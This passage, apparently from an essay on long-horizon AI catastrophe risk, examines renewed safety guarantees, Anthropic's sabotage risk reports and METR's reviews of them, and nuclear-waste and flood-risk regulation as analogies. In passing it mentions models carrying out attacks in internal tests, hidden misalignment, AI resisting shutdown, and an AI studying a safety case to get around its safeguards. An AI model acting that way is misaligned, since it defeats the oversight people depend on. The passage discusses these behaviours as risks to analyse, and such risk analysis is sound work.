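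For a guarantee over centuries, the most important condition in Plaut and colleagues' proof is that the mentor's policy stays fixed. The agent's situations can change over time, and so can the danger of each action, within limits. But if a later mentor would answer differently, what the agent learned earlier describes a different policy, and the proof no longer applies. Over 300 years, the mentor would have to be an institution, and few institutions last that long or keep the same policy while they do.

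The result also bounds the agent's risk only relative to the mentor's. If the mentor would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within 300 years, an agent with no excess risk would have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and say that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if there is no such mentor, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose. This advice is hard to follow for advanced AI, because people may want its help most with problems where they don't know the safe action themselves.

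### Current risk reports

AI developers already renew their safety claims, though every few months instead of over centuries. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the company's models as practice for regular reports. A new edition now comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also assesses some important models separately, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Its rating of the risk from misalignment has risen over this period:

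| Date of assessment | Models or period covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | February to July 2026 | Low |

The change to "low" followed cybersecurity incidents, including attacks that three of the company's models carried out during internal tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release its most capable model but was not slowing development more broadly. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic's staff were already using that model heavily to write software and produce training data.

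The ratings changed when the evidence did, which counts in favour of renewal. Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A certificate issued once and never reopened would still contain the mistake. But the earlier rating was too favourable while people were relying on it, and a correction after eleven months doesn't help if an irreversible failure has already happened.

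METR has reviewed these claims several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic's argument also applied to future models, but only within a stated scope. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

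That is bootstrapping, although the record was very short. By the rule of three, a month without a catastrophe rules out, on its own, only rates above one every ten days. METR could learn more than that because it was also looking for lesser incidents and signs of unexpected abilities, which would probably have appeared sooner.

In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for renewal because an approval is informative only if a dangerous system would probably have failed to get one. If a procedure approves every safe system and 70% of dangerous ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a system is safe by only about 1.4.

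Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but over a chain of 60 renewals, some developer might veto or redact an unfavourable review. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

The standard for renewing a guarantee can also change. If AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to help, Anthropic treats that as a possible sign that models are starting to improve themselves. In August it judged that its models had not reached this point, but it was less confident than before because, according to ai.rud.is, the models had become too capable for its best tests. METR thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had updated since its previous report.

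None of these assessments comes close to the guarantee a 300-year claim needs. Anthropic's August rating covers six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider trial covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had an assessment period of one month. The ratings are also expressed in words rather than numbers. Part of Anthropic's argument is that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". One reader may take that to mean 1% and another 5%, so their estimates of the remaining risk will differ by a factor of five.

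Future renewals may have less evidence to rely on. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to assess how overseeing AI systems might become harder. In its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which published the report, says it expects the quality of oversight to determine how far people can trust AI systems that take on longer and more autonomous tasks. If oversight gets harder, assessors could lose some of their ability to see what models are doing just when they can no longer argue that the models are too limited to cause a catastrophe.

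### Sixty renewals

Suppose that people renew a guarantee every five years for 300 years, and that each renewal leaves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe before the next. The total risk over the 60 periods is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{60} \approx 5.8\%$$

or nearly six times the 1% target. To meet the target, each period could carry a risk of at most about one in 6,000. The allowance shrinks as the renewals become more frequent:

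| Time between renewals | Renewals in 300 years | Total risk if each leaves 0.1% | Largest risk per period for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 12 | 1.2% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 5 years | 60 | 5.8% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 year | 300 | 26% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 months | 600 | 45% | 1 in 60,000 |

The table doesn't mean that people should check less often. If the hazard is constant, a system faces a tenth as much risk in six months as in five years, so the total risk is the same however people divide up the time. Frequent checks lower the total if they find problems sooner. They raise it only if each renewal adds risk of its own, for example by giving people an occasion to approve a dangerous new model.

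The figure of 0.1% also has to come from somewhere. Suppose that every five years, developers propose a new system that has a 2% chance of being one that would cause a catastrophe. If assessors catch 95% of the dangerous ones and stop them, the remaining risk is 0.1%. Small changes in how well they do this have large effects:

| What happens over the 300 years | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Assessors always catch 95% of dangerous systems | 5.8% |
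| They catch only 50% during one stretch of 50 years | 14% |
| They catch 95% for a century, then can no longer stop anything | 56% |

In the second case, the risk more than doubles even though the assessors are competent five-sixths of the time. In the third case, they may still recognise every dangerous system, but by then the system is too valuable or too powerful to switch off, or its owner has more influence than they do.

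The allowances in an error budget could shrink over time so that their total stayed within 1%. The assessors would then have to keep reducing the remaining risk, with evidence strong enough to support each reduction, even if the systems became harder to oversee.

This is why the chain is a plan rather than a guarantee. The people who issue the first five-year guarantee can support it with evidence about systems they have examined. They can't know whether the people doing the same job in 2150 will have the skill to recognise a dangerous system and the power to stop it. A claim today that the total probability of catastrophe will stay below 1% for 300 years depends on all 60 five-year guarantees, most of which will be issued by people not yet born.

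Whether developers should commit in advance to stopping is already disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic of the company, Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that Anthropic's revised safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei said the change was necessary for flexibility, and mentioned the delay of Mythos as one of several costly decisions the company had made for safety. That delay is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back, but outsiders can rely less on a promise to decide case by case than on a commitment, particularly when the decision-makers will change many times.

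### When the right to stop is enough

A defender of renewal can answer that people today only have to decide whether to use a system until its next review, not for the next 300 years. Similarly, we do not ask a pilot to prove at take-off that every later flight of the same aircraft will be safe. If people can stop using the system at the review, they need a guarantee only until then, and their successors can make the next decision with better evidence.

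Bishop and colleagues defend short-term claims about cars in a similar way. They say this is a more modest goal than certifying a vehicle for its whole life, but "its very modesty allows it to be argued and scrutinised rigorously". In some cases the accumulated record may eventually support the long-term claim that nobody could justify at the start.

This is a strong reply, but it makes the short guarantee harder to give. The guarantee has to cover the loss of the right to stop as well as catastrophe itself. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe before the next review, $s$ the chance that people lose the ability to stop the system in that time, and $c$ the chance of a later catastrophe if they do. The risk that they take on today is then roughly

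$$r + s\,c$$

With $r = 0.1\%$, $s = 2\%$ and $c = 50\%$, the total risk is 1.1%, of which 1 percentage point comes from losing the ability to stop. A review limited to catastrophe in the next five years would therefore miss most of the risk.

People can influence $s$ now, but they can't influence assessors in 2150. They can keep the older systems and skills needed to manage without the new system, practise switching it off, and check who has the authority to order a shutdown. A successful drill is evidence about something that already exists, but it shows only that the system can be stopped under the drill's conditions, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that would resist.

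Taking the decisions one at a time also creates a problem. Each of 60 generations of decision-makers could reasonably accept a 0.1% risk in return for five years of benefits, but together they would have accepted a risk of nearly 6%, which none of them had been asked to approve. The first generation is responsible for part of that total if its decision makes it hard for later generations to refuse the risk. If it leaves its successors truly free to stop, it has a better case that it is responsible only for its own five years, but it can't promise anyone that the total will stay below 1%.

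## How regulators set limits for thousands of years

Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and a repository has to contain it without further help once workers seal the site. Regulators can't rely on generations of future reviewers, so American regulators set limits in advance for the whole period, 10,000 years in one case and a million in another. Engineers who design flood defences plan for shorter periods, but they also have to state a risk for decades in which the climate will change.

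### Ten thousand years in a salt bed

At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, the US Department of Energy (DOE) buries waste from nuclear weapons work in deep salt layers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006) limit how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. Releases must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a listed set of amounts, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times those amounts. If the risk were constant, the first limit would allow a chance of about 1 in 95,000 a year. That is stricter than the 1 in 30,000 a year that meets the illustrative target for AI, although a release just above the listed amounts would be far less serious than a catastrophe.

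These rules contain all five parts of a guarantee, including the horizon that Levy and Perl's certificate lacks. The required 95% confidence applies to the results of a calculation. DOE runs a computer model many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, and each run produces a curve showing the chance of releases of each size. A rule that J. J. Keller reproduces requires at least 95% statistical confidence that the average of these curves meets the limits. DOE must also produce enough curves to be 95% sure that the highest one exceeds 99% of all the curves the model could give. With independent runs, that takes 299 curves, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

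This is the rule of three again, applied to runs of a model instead of years. It is easy to satisfy because a computer can repeat a 10,000-year simulation as many times as needed. But more runs don't make up for anything the model leaves out.

The regulations describe proof of future performance as "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" and require only a "reasonable expectation", based on the record before the regulator, that the repository will meet the limits.

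### What the rules leave out of the future

The guarantee depends most on its fifth part, the assumptions. DOE has to consider how rock, groundwater and climate might change, but it must assume that everything else will stay as it is when DOE prepares its application. *Recertification CARD No. 25*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review of DOE's compliance, explains that the aim is to avoid "unverifiable and unbounded speculation" about future societies, sciences and languages. EPA had found no acceptable method for predicting any of these.

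In its 2004 application, DOE used this rule to set aside 16 possible developments, including technological change, new kinds of farming, archaeological digs and greenhouse warming. It set aside greenhouse warming because people cause it, but it still had to consider natural climate cycles that would bring more rain. The rule thus treats human-caused and natural changes differently, even when their effects on the repository might be the same.

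DOE can't ignore people altogether, since somebody might drill into the waste while looking for oil. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006) fixes the rate of deep drilling by counting the wells drilled in the surrounding Delaware Basin over the previous 100 years. DOE must assume that drilling continues at random times and places, using present techniques. If drillers had sunk 1,000 deep wells in 10,000 square kilometres during that century, the rate would be one well per 1,000 square kilometres per year, and DOE would expect drillers to hit a repository covering half a square kilometre five times in 10,000 years.

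The calculated rate can be wrong even for the present. If drillers sank half of the century's wells in the last 20 years, the current rate is two and a half times the century's average. On the other hand, the oil may run out long before the 10,000 years are over. DOE's original application also assumed less drilling in the first 700 years, according to EPA's *CCA CARD 33* (1998). For mining, the regulations prescribe a probability of 1 in 100 per century instead of a calculated rate, according to FindLaw. This compounds to 63% over 10,000 years.

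These numbers are useful because DOE and its critics can calculate the risk from the same assumptions, and because DOE can't make a weak repository pass by predicting that future people will be careful. No one could defend any of the numbers as a forecast for the year 9000.

### How the limit at Yucca Mountain reached a million years

The other American standard is for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress chose as the site for spent nuclear fuel. The project later stalled, but the standard was still in force in July 2026. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) describes the long dispute over the standard's time horizon.

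Congress had required EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995, the Academy reported that there was "no scientific basis for limiting the time period" to 10,000 years or any other value. The largest doses might not reach people for several hundred thousand years. The Academy thought the local geology would be stable enough to assess for about a million years, so it recommended judging the repository by its highest risk within that period.

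EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years in 2001, mainly because projections become less certain with time. It asked DOE to calculate later doses too, but didn't set a limit on them. The state of Nevada and an environmental group sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period. The court found that EPA had departed from advice that Congress had told it to follow, and that EPA hadn't justified doing so on policy grounds, so the ruling doesn't show that million-year projections are reliable.

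The revised standard limits a person's radiation dose to 15 millirems a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirems a year after that, up to one million years. Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirems a year. EPA first proposed 350 millirems a year for the later period, but most commenters objected, many because they considered it unfair to future generations.

EPA had also proposed to judge the later period by the median of the projected doses, so that a few extreme results wouldn't dominate. Suppose 60 of 100 model runs give a dose of 10 millirems and the other 40 give 1,000. The median is 10, which meets the limit, but the mean is 406, which exceeds it. The final rule uses the mean. A bound on the probability of catastrophe must also use the mean, because when several models might be right, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities they give,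 weighted by how plausible each model is.

The looser limit for later years is harder to copy. EPA argued that a strict limit is not a reasonable test when projections are so uncertain, and other countries also give distant projections less weight. But uncertainty doesn't make a dose less harmful to the person who receives it. Loosening the limit would also raise the total probability allowed. If the allowed hazard of one in 30,000 a year rose after a century in the same proportion as the Yucca Mountain limit, the total over 300 years would be 4.7% instead of 1%.

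The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) covers a million years, but forbids DOE to project changes in society, human biology, knowledge or technology over that time. The limit applies to an imaginary person who, even in the year 500,000, lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two litres of it a day, and eats and lives like the present residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley.

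For human intrusion, DOE must assume that people looking for water use present methods to drill one hole straight through a decayed waste container, and don't seal the hole carefully. DOE must then show that the dose would still be within the limits. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the accident is, but the result doesn't cover two holes, or a hole that someone drills on purpose.

DOE can also leave out any natural event with less than one chance in 100 million of happening each year. Over a million years, the chance of each omitted event could reach almost 1%. The same cut-off would be much safer over 300 years, when that chance would be at most about three in a million. To apply it, though, an assessor has to know which events are that unlikely.

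### When the hundred-year flood stops being one

Flood engineers describe risk by a return period. A hundred-year flood is a water level with a 1% chance of being reached in any given year, so if that chance never changes, such floods come once a century on average. Engineers estimate the level from past records, which assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* reports that estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges in Britain all rely on this assumption, and that only average sea level is routinely treated as non-stationary.

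In 2008, P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared that "stationarity is dead", an argument that Milly, Betancourt and colleagues restate in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015). Climate change alters how much water the air can hold, how hard it rains and how much snow collects in the mountains, so past records no longer describe the floods to come. When a city spread across a river basin, engineers could learn from other basins where this had already happened, but they have no other planet from which to learn about the effects of climate change.

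Several hydrologists objected. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announcement premature because nearly every model of a changing series still contains a stationary part. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, argued that a non-stationary model needs a definite rule for how the probabilities will change, and that a wrong rule can make predictions worse. They recommend a stationary model with wider uncertainty when people know that conditions will change but can't predict how.

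They show how the widening works with a simple case. If a quantity varies around its average with standard deviation $\sigma_X$, and the average itself shifts unpredictably with standard deviation $\sigma_Z$, the combined standard deviation is

$$\sigma_Y = \sqrt{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

Suppose the highest water level each year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 cm, and a flood wall stands 120 cm above the average. Water tops the wall about once in 30,000 years. If the average also shifts unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 40 cm, the combined standard deviation is 50 cm and water tops the wall about once in 120 years, which is about 260 times as often.

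Someone still has to estimate the 40 cm figure. Engineers can measure past shifts in old records if the average has always shifted like this, but those records can't show how large the shifts will be if the cause is new. Milly and colleagues also point out that using a wider distribution for the future than for the past is a departure from stationarity, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

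Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reworked published studies of three American rivers. They found that when engineers fit a trend to past floods without knowing its cause, uncertainty about the trend's form can cancel any practical gain. The approach also requires the trend to continue for the whole life of the structure. They recommend keeping stationary models that properly account for uncertainty, unless a well-defined mechanism explains the change.

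Milly and colleagues accept that flood records alone may not reveal a trend, but a trend too small to detect today can still matter over the life of a dam. They would estimate such a trend by combining physics, climate models, records and expert opinion. They concede that nobody has found a satisfactory replacement for stationarity.

Both sides therefore agree that data on past floods are not enough. They disagree about when outside knowledge is good enough to replace a constant probability with a changing one. Under the two-worlds argument, anyone who wants to bound a future hazard must make the same decision.

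### Risk over the life of a wall

Once engineers have chosen a rule for how the risk changes over time, they can state it without assuming it is constant. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose specifying a period and a probability for the whole period. For example, an engineer might ask for the water level that has a 5% chance of being exceeded at least once in the next 50 years. This has the same form as a limit of 1% over 300 years.

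For example, suppose the yearly chance that water tops a certain wall is 1% in the first year and rises by 0.02 percentage points every year after that:

| Years after construction | Chance in that year | Total risk so far, rising chance | Total risk so far, constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 1.58% | 32% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.98% | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 2.98% | 87% | 63% |

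The return period no longer has a single meaning. In the first year it is 100 years, and in the fiftieth it is about 50. TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* gives one replacement, the expected waiting time until the first flood. If $p_t$ is the chance in year $t$, that is

$$1 + \sum_{x=1}^{\infty}\ \prod_{t=1}^{x}(1-p_t)$$

For this wall it comes to about 55 years. People who heard "hundred-year flood" when the wall was built would probably have expected to wait almost twice as long.

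Engineers can also start from the design life and work out how high the wall must be. To keep the total risk over 50 years to 5%, the yearly chance could be one in 975 if it stayed constant. If it grows in the same proportion as in the table, it has to start at about one in 1,450, which requires a higher wall.

These totals are only as accurate as the assumed trend. If the chance rises twice as fast, the risk for the first wall over 50 years is 63% instead of 53%. Engineers can tolerate that kind of error because they can raise the wall later, and even a terrible flood leaves people able to do so.

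### A stipulated future for AI

For both the repository rules and the flood calculations, regulators fix some assumptions about the future and bound the risk given those assumptions. As with a safety argument that might be wrong, the total probability of catastrophe also depends on what happens if the assumptions fail, and regulators have no bound for that case.

The condition is almost certain to fail for a repository, because nobody expects technology to stand still for 10,000 years. The certified figure is still useful if the risk would be similar in other futures, and there is some reason to think it would be. New inventions won't change the salt and rock around the waste, and many social changes affect who drinks the water more than whether waste gets into it. Some changes, such as better cancer treatments, would lower the risk, while others, such as a collapse in which people forgot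 where the waste was, would raise it. The stipulated future falls roughly between these.

An AI certificate on the same terms would assume that knowledge, technology and behaviour, the main sources of the risk, stay as they were when the developer applied. A certificate from March 2023 would have applied only to a world in which no model ever surpassed GPT-4. Suppose a regulator shows that the risk over 300 years is at most 0.1% if AI stops advancing, and gives that future a 1% probability. The certified figure then hardly affects the total risk, which is about 0.2% if the risk in all other futures is 0.2%, and about 20% if that risk is 20%.

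Using past rates to set the hazard also fails for AI. The WIPP rule works because people have drilled thousands of wells that DOE can count. There were no AI catastrophes in the past century, so the same rule would set the hazard at zero, and no developer would have to reduce it.

Prescribed scenarios are more useful. A regulator could require every developer to show what would happen if someone stole a copy of its model, much as DOE has to analyse one borehole. Developers could then compare designs and find weaknesses. But the WIPP rule also declares accidental drilling the most severe kind of human intrusion, and a regulator has no basis for naming the most severe thing people might do with future AI. Unlike a driller looking for water, an attacker might study the safety case first, and so might an AI trying to get around its safeguards.

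The Academy's reason for choosing a million-year horizon is the one that best applies to AI. It limited the horizon to the period over which the geology was predictable. By the same principle, guarantees for AI would last months or a few years.

A defender of stipulated futures could say they were meant to divide responsibility, not to forecast. DOE answers for its repository, and later generations answer for what they do near it. A similar rule could be a fair way to judge an AI developer, because a developer can't control what every other company will build. But the public couldn't use the rule to learn how likely a catastrophe is, because dangers that no one is responsible for still add to the total probability.

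Regulators could also try to make the stipulation true. A law might forbid AI systems above a certain capability, and assessors could then bound the risk from the systems still allowed. Suppose they show that the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.5% over 300 years while the law holds, and 10% if it ever lapses. To keep the total risk within 1%, the chance of a lapse during that period can be at most about 5%, or one in 5,500 a year. National constitutions, which are usually harder to change than ordinary laws, have seldom lasted close to 300 years.
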